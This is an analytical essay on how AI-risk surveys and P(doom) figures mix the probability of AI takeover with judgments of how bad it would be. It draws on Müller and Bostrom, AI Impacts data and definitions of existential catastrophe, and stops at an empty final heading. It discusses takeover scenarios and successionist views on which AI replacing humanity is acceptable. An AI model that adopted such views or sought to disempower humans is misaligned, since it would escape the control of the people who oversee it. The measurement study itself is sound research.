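# How surveys and forecasts of AI risk mix the probability of AI takeover with its badness

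## What a single risk number can hide

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence are usually given as a single percentage. Researchers ask people who build or study AI systems, or practised forecasters, how likely AI is to lead to some disastrous outcome, but the outcomes they ask about differ a good deal. Some questions are about human extinction. Others are about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against or without the will of humans. People may or may not survive a takeover, and the term doesn't specify whether the result is bad. Many questions, though, define the outcome mainly by how bad it would be. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example, and other surveys use the phrase "existential catastrophe".

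To answer a question of that last sort, a respondent has to estimate an event probability and make a badness judgment. An event probability is the probability of an outcome described without words such as "bad" or "catastrophe". A badness judgment is a view of how bad the outcome would be if it happened. A question whose single answer depends on both is a mixed question. A low answer to it may mean that the respondent thinks the outcome probably won't happen, or that they think it could easily happen but would not be so bad.

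Survey researchers have long warned against double-barrelled questions, which ask people to evaluate more than one thing but give only one answer. The mixed question is closely related. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in President Obama "to handle domestic and foreign policy". Someone who trusts him on domestic policy but not foreign policy has no good answer, and an analyst who sees a middling reply cannot tell which half of the question produced it. Pew advises asking two separate questions.

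In *Double Barreled Questions*, Menold (2020) ran two randomized experiments comparing questions that ask about two things at once with versions that ask about only one of them. The average answers differed between versions, and at least one of the single versions better measured what it was supposed to measure. Respondents took no longer to answer the double questions, and sometimes took less time. Menold concludes that people may pick up one element and disregard the other. Not every study of double-barrelled questions has found them worse than plain ones, and applying the result to AI risk is a guess. If it does apply, some respondents to a mixed question estimate how likely a takeover is without rating how bad it would be, while others react to how bad it would be and hardly consider its likelihood.

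The Obama question joins two separate topics with "and", and no rule exists for combining the two answers. A mixed question differs because its description of the event includes the value judgment, so a careful respondent has a rule to follow.

### One forecast, three answers

Suppose the respondent divides the future into outcomes that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility. Then:

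**reported risk = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome) × (probability that it would count as "extremely bad" by the respondent's standard)**

The first factor is the probability of an event. The second is the respondent's judgment of how bad the outcome would be, compressed to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means she would certainly call it extremely bad and 0 means she certainly would not.

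Suppose three people all assign a 10% chance to an AI takeover that ends in extinction, 20% to a takeover that humans survive without any power over their future, and 70% to humans keeping control. They also agree that nothing extremely bad would happen if humans kept control. They differ only in how bad they think each kind of takeover would be.

| Standard | Takeover, extinction (10%) | Takeover, powerless survival (20%) | Human control (70%) | Reported risk |
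|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both takeovers are extremely bad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| Only extinction is extremely bad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| The AIs are humanity's heirs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An observer who has only the answers 30%, 10% and 0% will probably take the first person for a pessimist about the technology and the third for an optimist. In fact they disagree about nothing that will happen. Evidence about AI systems would not bring them together either. If a new finding led all three to double the probability of each takeover, their answers would become 60%, 20% and 0%, which is further apart than before. (The third person is a successionist, someone who holds that the replacement of humanity by AI would be acceptable or good.)

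Respondents who report the same risk can disagree about how likely takeover is. Suppose two respondents each report a 3% risk and have only takeover in mind. One may think that takeover has a 3% chance of happening and would certainly be terrible (0.03 × 1 = 0.03). The other may think that it has a 30% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of being terrible (0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03). A reported risk of 3% is therefore consistent with any probability of takeover from 3% to 100%. The probability could be even lower than 3% if the respondent was also counting some other disaster, such as a permanent human dictatorship that relies on AI.

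A respondent might say that a takeover would be terrible "one time in ten" for two different reasons. "Takeover" covers both AIs that exterminate people and AIs that look after them, so a respondent with settled values may say 0.1 because she expects the second kind nine times in ten. Her 0.1 is then a forecast, and a finer list of outcomes would turn it into ordinary event probabilities. Another respondent might picture the outcome in full detail and still not know whether it would be terrible, for instance because she is unsure whether the lives of AI systems matter morally. A finer list would not resolve her uncertainty. So the formula does not separate facts from values perfectly, and how well it does so depends on how detailed the outcomes are.

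### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The term "existential catastrophe" involves a value judgment, though a respondent might think it neutral because it sounds more technical than "extremely bad". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, wrote in 2002 of an "adverse outcome" that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had changed the second half to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", so anyone who applies that wording has to decide which developments are desirable.

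Toby Ord's shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It has no openly evaluative word, and Ord leaves the content of "potential" to a period of collective discussion, which he calls the Long Reflection, after humanity has reduced the risks. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first saying what that potential is. This seems right, at least outside the easy cases. Almost everyone would agree that an asteroid strike removes good options, but whether a comfortable life under the guardianship of AI systems does so depends on what a person wants from the future.

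Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, propose a third definition to address a different problem. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's wording does not settle whether this is an existential catastrophe, because the loss may not be permanent. They instead define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. This definition settles the regime case, but it also makes a judgment of badness central to what counts as an existential catastrophe.

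The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the idea exact. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. C is then an existential catastrophe if

**E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))**

where α is some large fraction below 1. In words, C has to destroy a large share of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves adds that the definition should count what C would bring about and not what C would be evidence for. Otherwise the discovery of a secret, permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe in its own right, on top of the dictatorship.

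Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on value judgments, as an invented example shows. Suppose E is 100 and E(X) is 0, and someone thinks that a takeover leaving humans alive but powerless would lower the figure to 40, a loss of 60. Greaves would accept either 50% or 90% for α, and this takeover is an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%. Someone else might expect the AIs to have lives as good as ours and leave the figure at 100, so the takeover would not be a catastrophe for any choice of α.

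Greaves's own discussion comes close to that second person's view. She holds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by artificial intelligence "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even if AI that feels nothing took over and humans died out, there would be no existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. A respondent who reasoned this way could be nearly certain of human extinction and still sincerely report a small probability of existential catastrophe.

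She also notes that people dispute whether early extinction would be so bad. The claim that it would be so bad follows naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness support the claim less.

Values can also raise the number. Cremer and Kemp point out that, on Bostrom's account, a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. Many people would consider that an excellent outcome. Cremer and Kemp also report that the media repeatedly present Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, a much narrower event.

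P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, has all of these problems and is even less clear, because people usually exchange the figure without defining the outcome. For example, AI systems might take the rest of the reachable universe and leave humans the solar system, where they live comfortably but are permanently outmatched. Some people would be content with that future, but on Bostrom's definition it looks like an existential catastrophe, unless what the AIs do with everything else is itself a desirable development. Someone who was content with this future and thought it very likely could give a P(doom) of 10% and a 90% probability of existential catastrophe without contradiction. People also often give the figure without a date and without saying whether it assumes that governments carry on as they are.

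People who like the shorthand say it is good enough for rough sorting. Someone at 0.1% and someone at 50% surely see the matter differently, and it helps to learn that early in a conversation. This is fair as long as both would call the same outcomes doom. In the example above, the answers ranged from 0% to 30% even though the forecasts were the same.

### When the mixed number is the one to want

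There is still a good case for asking the mixed question, because people use risk estimates to decide what to do, and they would have little reason to prevent a takeover that turned out well. The probability of takeover is only one input to a decision about how much to spend on prevention, which depends more directly on the probability of a bad outcome. Greaves makes the same point about the concept of existential catastrophe, arguing that the purpose of discussing such catastrophes is "essentially evaluative" because they matter for how bad they would be.

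A mixed question can also cover disasters that nobody thought to list. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Someone who counts only extinctions would date the catastrophe to the eruption, although most of the damage came with the regime. An extinction forecast that stopped at 2100 would not include the regime. A respondent asked about "extremely bad" outcomes can include it without prompting.

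A purely descriptive definition would not remove disagreements about value either. Greaves notes that people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad existential catastrophes are but disagree about which events count. Greaves thinks neither is clearly better for discussion. For someone reading a survey, however, agreement on the events is more useful, because every respondent's probability then refers to the same thing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, similarly chose to focus their research agenda on human extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are interested in wider definitions, but they recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term is adequate. Even extinction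 requires a decision about who counts as human or as a descendant of humans, but survey designers can write that decision down before anyone answers.

A number that mixes the probability of AI takeover with its badness is most useful for a decision when the person who answers and the person who decides have the same values. With AI risk, they are often different people. A government consults machine-learning researchers for their knowledge of the technology, which gives them no special authority on whether AI systems would be acceptable successors to humanity. The number is also crude, because every outcome past the "extremely bad" line counts as equally bad.

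Suppose a legislator considers both kinds of takeover extremely bad and asks the third person in the example to estimate the risk. That person answers 0%, although their forecast implies a 30% risk by the legislator's standard. If given the three event probabilities, the legislator could have calculated the 30%, but nobody can work out those probabilities from the 0%.

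## The "extremely bad" scale in surveys of AI researchers

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, asking among other things about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll as a forerunner of their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked experts to grade the long-run impact of advanced AI on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad, rather than asking about takeover. AI Impacts has used nearly the same question since 2016.

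### Müller and Bostrom's five grades

Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five options, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

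The survey went to four groups, and 170 of 549 people replied, or 31%. These are the average probabilities, in percent:

| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
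| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

The overall figure for "extremely bad" is 18% in large part because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at the AGI conferences. If each group had equal weight, the figure would be 14%.

The AGI group gave the worst option four times as much probability as the Greek researchers did. Perhaps they thought disaster was more likely, but they may also have understood the option differently. They had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, one of them on the impacts and risks of AGI, so many of them probably knew "existential catastrophe" in Bostrom's sense, which covers much more than extinction. A member of the Greek association may have taken it to mean that everyone dies.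 If so, part of the gap comes from what people counted as an existential catastrophe. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the AGI group also seem to have expected large effects in both directions, giving an above-average 28% to "extremely good" and only 12% to "more or less neutral".

Müller and Bostrom worried about who had declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed a random sample of 28 non-respondents to reply and got three more answers, which gave no sign that sceptics about the arrival date had been less likely to reply. They compared answers only on when HLMI would arrive, so the check doesn't show whether non-respondents would have chosen differently among the five grades.

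### The AI Impacts version

AI Impacts made the assumption more demanding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) explains that in AI Impacts' surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assume that this will happen at some point and say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divide 100% among the same five grades, but the wording in brackets is different. The best grade is now "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

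A respondent might enter 10, 40, 30, 15 and 5, from best to worst, and the 5 is later quoted as that person's estimate of the risk. The estimate is conditional, so a researcher who doubts that machines will ever do every task better than people still has to answer as if they will. If she thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of ever arriving, her 5% implies a 3% chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly.

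Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "e.g. human extinction" introduced a phrase that everybody understands. Müller and Bostrom's bracketed term also looks like a definition of "extremely bad", whereas "e.g." introduces one example and leaves the rest of the category open.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, 559 of whom answered the five-grade question. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and had 2,778 participants, 2,704 of whom answered the question. AI Impacts kept the wording of most questions the same, according to its page on the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are easy to compare. The wider sample probably had little effect on the comparison, because researchers from the two original conferences had similar views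 to the rest.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. Portfolio.hu reports answers to a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but none for the five grades. Grace and colleagues' figures for those grades end in 2023.

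Response rates this low raise the concern that worried people are more likely to answer. An earlier preprint of the journal paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports a 15% rate for 2023 and describes it as within the typical range for a large expert survey. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought in more replies. Grace and colleagues also compared participants with non-participants and found no bias that would change the results much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

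When a question mixes probability with badness, respondents could also be unrepresentative in their values. They might make the same forecasts as people who didn't respond but have a different idea of what counts as extremely bad. Similar response rates across groups of researchers are reassuring but don't rule this out.

### What the answers look like

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against the common misreading that 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

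The median can stay steady while the answers around it change a good deal. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who put at least 50% on the worst grade rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. In 2022, 48% of respondents put at least 10% on it, so a few more answers of that size would have doubled the median. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%. The mean was higher than the median in both years because a minority gave very large numbers. According to the preprint, one in ten respondents in 2023 put at least 25% on the worst grade.

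The mean probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell between 2022 and 2023, but this does not clearly show that they became less afraid. Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of extremely good outcomes fell too, so answers moved towards the middle of the scale. Researchers may have come to expect milder effects from HLMI, or they may have become stricter about the word "extremely". A respondent who reclassified human survival without power from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad" would report a lower risk without changing their forecast of what will happen.

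The median for "extremely good" had already halved, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from the same two conferences about the same five grades, and 524 of the 2,652 contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report that survey's medians as 20% for "extremely good" and 2% for "extremely bad". The 2% is less than half of what AI Impacts found before and after in much the same population, which gives some idea of how much these medians can vary between surveys.

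Small differences in presentation can also change respondents' answers. As an extreme case, Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates had seen example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but anyone given five boxes to fill in might be inclined to put a small probability in each, and 5% is a natural choice.

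The full set of five answers is more reliable than the single number for the worst grade. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". So most respondents were unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad, and this finding does not depend much on where each person drew the line between grades.

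### What respondents have to settle for themselves

AI Impacts defines HLMI but not "humanity", "extremely bad" or "in the long run". Few respondents probably think about this, but they can hardly avoid interpreting the terms in some way, and their interpretation can change their answer.

"Humanity" could mean the people alive now, the human species, or everything that descends from us, including uploaded minds and perhaps AI systems. A successionist might see a 60% chance that AI systems take control without human consent, people die out over several generations, and the AIs go on to have rich and happy lives. The same person might see a 10% chance that AIs with no inner life take over and people die out, and a 30% chance that humans keep control and flourish.

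If she counts worthy AI successors as part of humanity, she can enter 90% for "extremely good" and 10% for "extremely bad". This puts most of the takeovers she expects in the best category, alongside "rapid growth in human flourishing". She would enter the same figures if she ignored the words "on humanity" and graded the future as a whole. But if she takes humanity to mean the human species, she has to follow the example in brackets and count both kinds of takeover as "extremely bad", so she enters 30% for "extremely good" and 70% for "extremely bad". The risk she reports is therefore 10% or 70% depending on how she reads the question, even though her forecast and values are the same.

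The bracketed example, "human extinction", does push respondents towards the larger number. A respondent who reads "on humanity" and "human extinction" literally will put extinction in the worst grade, even if she would welcome it. This counts in favour of the AI Impacts wording over Müller and Bostrom's, since on some views a happy succession is not an existential catastrophe.

The bracketed examples don't show respondents how to rate a takeover that leaves people comfortable but powerless. Respondents who value self-government may call this extremely bad. Others will call it on balance bad or more or less neutral, and those who think mainly about disease and poverty could call it good. The scale also has no step between "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", so a respondent who thinks the outcome is very bad must choose one of the two. If she chooses "on balance bad", the outcome isn't counted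 in the headline figure.

Adding the two bad grades together gives a figure that doesn't depend on where each respondent draws the line between them. In 2022 the means were 17% for "on balance bad" and 14% for "extremely bad", and AI Impacts highlights their sum, 31%. Müller and Bostrom's two figures, 13% and 18%, also add up to 31%, but this may well be a coincidence, since their survey had different respondents and defined HLMI differently. But the sum mixes extinction with outcomes that are only somewhat worse than a future without HLMI, and it still leaves out futures in which humans survive without power if a respondent rates those as neutral or good.

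The "e.g." in "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is ambiguous. A respondent may take extinction as the mildest outcome that counts, a typical one, or the worst possible. If it is the mildest, a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts only if it is as bad as extinction. On a looser reading, a world war that kills a tenth of the population might count too. Grace and colleagues lean towards the strict reading when they summarise their results, describing the worst grade and some more specific questions together as being about outcomes "as bad as human extinction". There is some reason for this, since respondents gave broadly similar answers when asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But the wording of the five-grade question sets no such minimum.

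Disasters that involve no takeover can also count as "extremely bad", such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. People who quote the results tend to overlook this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the question accurately and mentions that the estimates assume HLMI. But it cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome to support a claim of broad consensus about catastrophe from *misaligned* AI, meaning AI systems with goals that people did not intend. Respondents had no way to say whether misalignment was the cause they had in mind.

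### The case for the scale

Müller and Bostrom wanted many busy people to answer, so they asked only four questions about the future of AI, with simple choices. A list of precisely described futures would have taken experts longer and required them to accept Müller and Bostrom's picture of what might go wrong. Dreyfus's refusal suggests that some would have declined. Experts can use five plain grades whether they find talk of AI takeover silly or think about it constantly.

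The grades also cover every possible outcome, and the answers must add up to 100%, so a respondent who gives more probability to bad outcomes must give less to others. This makes the scale much more informative than a question about optimism. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 survey by The Generation Lab in which 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". That answer doesn't show how many of the optimists also see a real chance of disaster. Among respondents to the five-grade question, nearly half of the optimists did.

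Sometimes a reader wants a researcher's own judgment of whether HLMI would be good or bad overall, and the five grades provide it. For example, HLMI might end most diseases and also leave people with little say over their future. Separate probabilities for these two outcomes would not show whether the researcher thinks the combination is good on balance.

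## "Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment": a more specific question

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, came to think that "extremely bad" did not make clear how bad an outcome had to be, so in 2022 she added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One is about the probability that future AI advances will cause this, and the other is about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems will cause it. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version that covers only the next 100 years. None of the three questions is conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing.

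Each respondent sees one version, which AI Impacts assigns at random, and enters a single probability. Grace and colleagues give these results:

| Version | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause it | mean 15.7%, median 5% (149 people) | mean 16.2%, median 5% (1,321 people) |
| Loss of control: human inability to control AI causes it | mean 20.5%, median 10% (162 people) | mean 19.4%, median 10% (661 people) |
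| 100 years: future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | mean 14.4%, median 5% (655 people) |

As with the five-grade question, a minority of very large answers raises the means. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general version in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

For the December 2024 round, Portfolio.hu reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the general version. With all three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. A few more people answering 10% instead of 5% could have moved the median.

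### What the wording settles and what it leaves open

The new wording removes some of the ambiguity in the five-grade question. It uses "the human species" instead of "humanity", so a respondent can't count AI successors as surviving humans. Someone who would welcome such successors still has to report the chance that people die out. The word "permanent" excludes a temporary loss of power, and whether a loss would be permanent is a forecasting question.

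"Severe" is harder to interpret, because it could describe either how much power people lose or how bad the loss would be. Extinction ends all human power, so on the first reading, a similarly severe disempowerment leaves people alive but with practically no say in their future. A respondent can estimate the chance of that without deciding whether it would be bad. On the second reading, she has to judge whether being powerless would be about as bad as extinction.

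A researcher might give a 4% chance to extinction and a 20% chance to a future in which AI systems run the world permanently and keep people healthy and entertained, but never let them decide anything important. She would answer 24% if she took "similarly severe" to mean how much power people lose, but 4% if she took it to mean how bad the outcome is and thought this future far better than extinction.

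The comparison with extinction also depends on why a respondent thinks extinction would be bad. Someone concerned mainly about billions of people dying will probably consider comfortable powerlessness much less severe, while someone concerned mainly about humanity losing a long and valuable future may see little difference between the two.

Some futures are hard to classify on either reading. People might willingly hand over power to AI systems, and a respondent who approves might not call this "disempowerment". A permanent world dictatorship that relies on AI would leave nearly everyone powerless, but the dictators would be human, so humans would still be in control.

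Like the five-grade question, the general version covers disasters that involve no AI takeover. The loss-of-control version excludes these and is the closest of the three to a question about takeover. But it doesn't count a takeover that leaves people in a tolerable position, unless the respondent considers any such loss of power severe.

A single answer also doesn't show how much of the probability is for extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 results gave versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But a researcher who answered 5% might have meant 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment.

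### Why the narrower question drew higher answers

If human inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it too. The loss-of-control version therefore describes one way the general version's event could happen, so its probability should be no higher. Yet the loss-of-control version had a higher mean and median in both years.

Different people answered the two versions, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent. Grace has suggested that having different respondents may fully explain the difference in results, because the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The full results partly support her. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. The 51.4% must be for the loss-of-control version, because only that version had a median of 10%. A slightly lower share would have brought that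 median down.

The difference in means is harder to attribute to chance, so the wording probably had some effect. In 2023 the difference was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Random assignment alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 difference was in the same direction, though the samples were small.

It could have done so by making the disaster easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" begins to describe how the disaster would happen, while "future AI advances" leaves that open.

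Respondents may also have read the question as conditional, assuming that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and estimating the chance that extinction or disempowerment would follow. A higher answer would then make sense. Or they may have thought that losing control of AI is itself disempowerment. In that case, the wording changed which outcomes they counted, and their forecasts could have been the same as everyone else's.

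The mean answer to the 100-year version was only 1.8 percentage points below the mean for the general version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two means would imply that researchers expect almost nine tenths of the risk to fall within a century, though people who saw the general version may not have been thinking further ahead than that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses the 100-year answer only as a minimum, since a 5% chance within 100 years means at least a 5% chance for all time.

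### 16.2% against 9%

In 2023 the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 16.2% on the general version. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome on the five-grade question was only 9%. If respondents were consistent and considered all extinction and disempowerment of this kind extremely bad, the second number should have been at least as large as the first:

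**P(extremely bad, given HLMI) ≥ P(extinction or disempowerment, given HLMI) ≥ P(extinction or disempowerment)**

The first inequality holds because the worst grade would include every such outcome, along with others such as a terrible war. The second holds if AI is at least as likely to cause extinction or disempowerment in a world with HLMI as in a world without it. The surveyed means are 9% for the far-left term and 16.2% for the far-right term.

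The problem remains even without the assumption about HLMI. Suppose HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving and the risk is 9% if it does. That contributes 7.2 points to the overall risk of 16.2%. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so 45% of those futures would have to end in extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. A less capable AI could conceivably kill everyone before anyone built HLMI, but few researchers can think this is so likely. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because the standard error of the 16.2% is only about 0.6 points.

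Both medians were 5%, so the gap comes mainly from the larger answers. Only one respondent in ten had put 25% or more in the worst grade. On the general version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

Differences in values could produce this pattern. A researcher might give extinction a 3% chance and powerless survival a 17% chance, and so answer 20% on the general version. If she thinks powerless survival would be bad but not extremely bad, she puts 3% in the worst grade and 17% under "on balance bad". Her answers are consistent if she takes "severe" to mean a great loss of power. If she takes it to mean as bad as extinction, the 17% should also go in the worst grade, which has extinction as its example. The next grade held enough probability for this explanation to work, since the median for "on balance bad" was 15%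 among both academic and industry researchers.

Another explanation is partition dependence, the tendency for people's probabilities to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Someone who is unsure tends to start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 20% when there are five grades and 50% when an event either happens or doesn't. The same person would therefore give a higher probability to a single event than to one of five grades.

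A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect would have to be. If 24% of respondents split their probability equally and the rest gave an average of 5.5% on both questions, the means would be:

- single event: 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 5.5% ≈ 16.2%
- worst of five grades: 0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 5.5% ≈ 9%

This would reproduce both means and is compatible with both medians. But it requires nearly a quarter of a sample of published AI researchers to answer "fifty-fifty" on extinction or disempowerment, which seems like a lot. A smaller effect spread across all respondents would not fit the data. If every respondent gave 24% weight to an equal split, nobody could answer below 12% on the general version, but half answered 5% or less.

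Carelessness would have much the same effect. Someone who enters numbers at random will average 50% on a single event and 20% on each of five grades. Grace and colleagues found that 196 of the 2,778 participants, or 7%, at least once gave a lower probability that something would have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. If those people also answered the risk questions at random, they would account for about 2 of the 7 points (0.07 × 30 = 2.1). Other respondents may have been careless without making this mistake.

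The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. The five grades came early in the survey, and the question about extinction or disempowerment came at the end. By then some respondents had read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". People who had thought a lot about the topic gave a median of 9% on extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. This is weak evidence that thinking about the topic raises people's estimates, because people who are already worried probably think about it more.

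The 2022 results make it less likely that the format explains the whole gap. That year the mean was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general version, a gap of less than 2 points, even though respondents had the same five boxes and the same single event. For equal splitting alone to explain the change, the share of people who split equally would have to have risen from about 6% to 24% in little more than a year.

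Only the "extremely bad" mean changed much between the two years. The means for the general and loss-of-control versions each moved by about a point or less. This suggests that researchers were no less worried about extinction or disempowerment but counted fewer such outcomes as "extremely bad", perhaps because they had become stricter about the word "extremely".

This is uncertain for two reasons. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, so the true gap that year could have been 5 points, though probably not 7. The 2023 survey also added questions about various risks, and half of its respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before they reached the five grades. This may have led them to put more weight on milder harms. If so, the worst grade should have a lower mean in that half than in the other.

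### Whether the two questions capture the same outcomes

Grace and colleagues write that the similar medians "might suggest" that most of the "extremely bad" answers were about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

Their reasoning is sound if the worst grade includes all such extinction and disempowerment. Any extra probability in that grade would then be for other outcomes, and equal medians would leave little probability for those. But the means cast doubt on that assumption. If some respondents left survival without power out of the worst grade, they could have assigned more of that grade's probability to wars, dictatorships or anything else they thought extremely bad, and the medians could still have matched.

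A respondent might, for instance, give 1% to extinction, 4% to comfortable powerlessness and 4% to a permanent dictatorship. She could answer 5% to both questions by counting powerlessness in one and dictatorship in the other. The two answers would share only the 1% for extinction. Many people may also have entered 5% both times without calculating either answer.

The similar medians still suggest that the "extremely bad" figure doesn't exaggerate the probability researchers give to extinction and similarly severe disempowerment combined. If respondents had been counting outcomes much less serious than extinction as "extremely bad", a question that named extinction should have drawn much lower answers. It did not, and the mean was higher. It remains unknown how much of that probability is for extinction alone.

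Grace and colleagues compare medians and shares for whole groups. A better test would compare each person's two answers, since nearly every respondent in 2023 answered both the five-grade question and one of the three versions. Kauk gives a public repository for the survey data, and AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of the survey in December 2024, so other researchers could run this comparison.

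A respondent might answer 30% on the general version and put 5% in the worst grade. If she put another 30% under "on balance bad", she may well think that powerlessness is bad but not extremely bad. If she put only 5% there and 90% under neutral or good outcomes, she must see at least 20 points of the extinction or disempowerment she expects as neutral or good, unless her answers are inconsistent. Many answers of the first kind would support the explanation from values. Partition dependence would be the better explanation if the gap came mostly from people who answered 50% on the single event and put about 20% in each of the five grades.

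Such a test would still be indirect. The survey has no question about how good or bad it would be for humans to survive without power, so an analyst would have to guess why respondents gave the probabilities they did.

### Objections to asking about extinction at all

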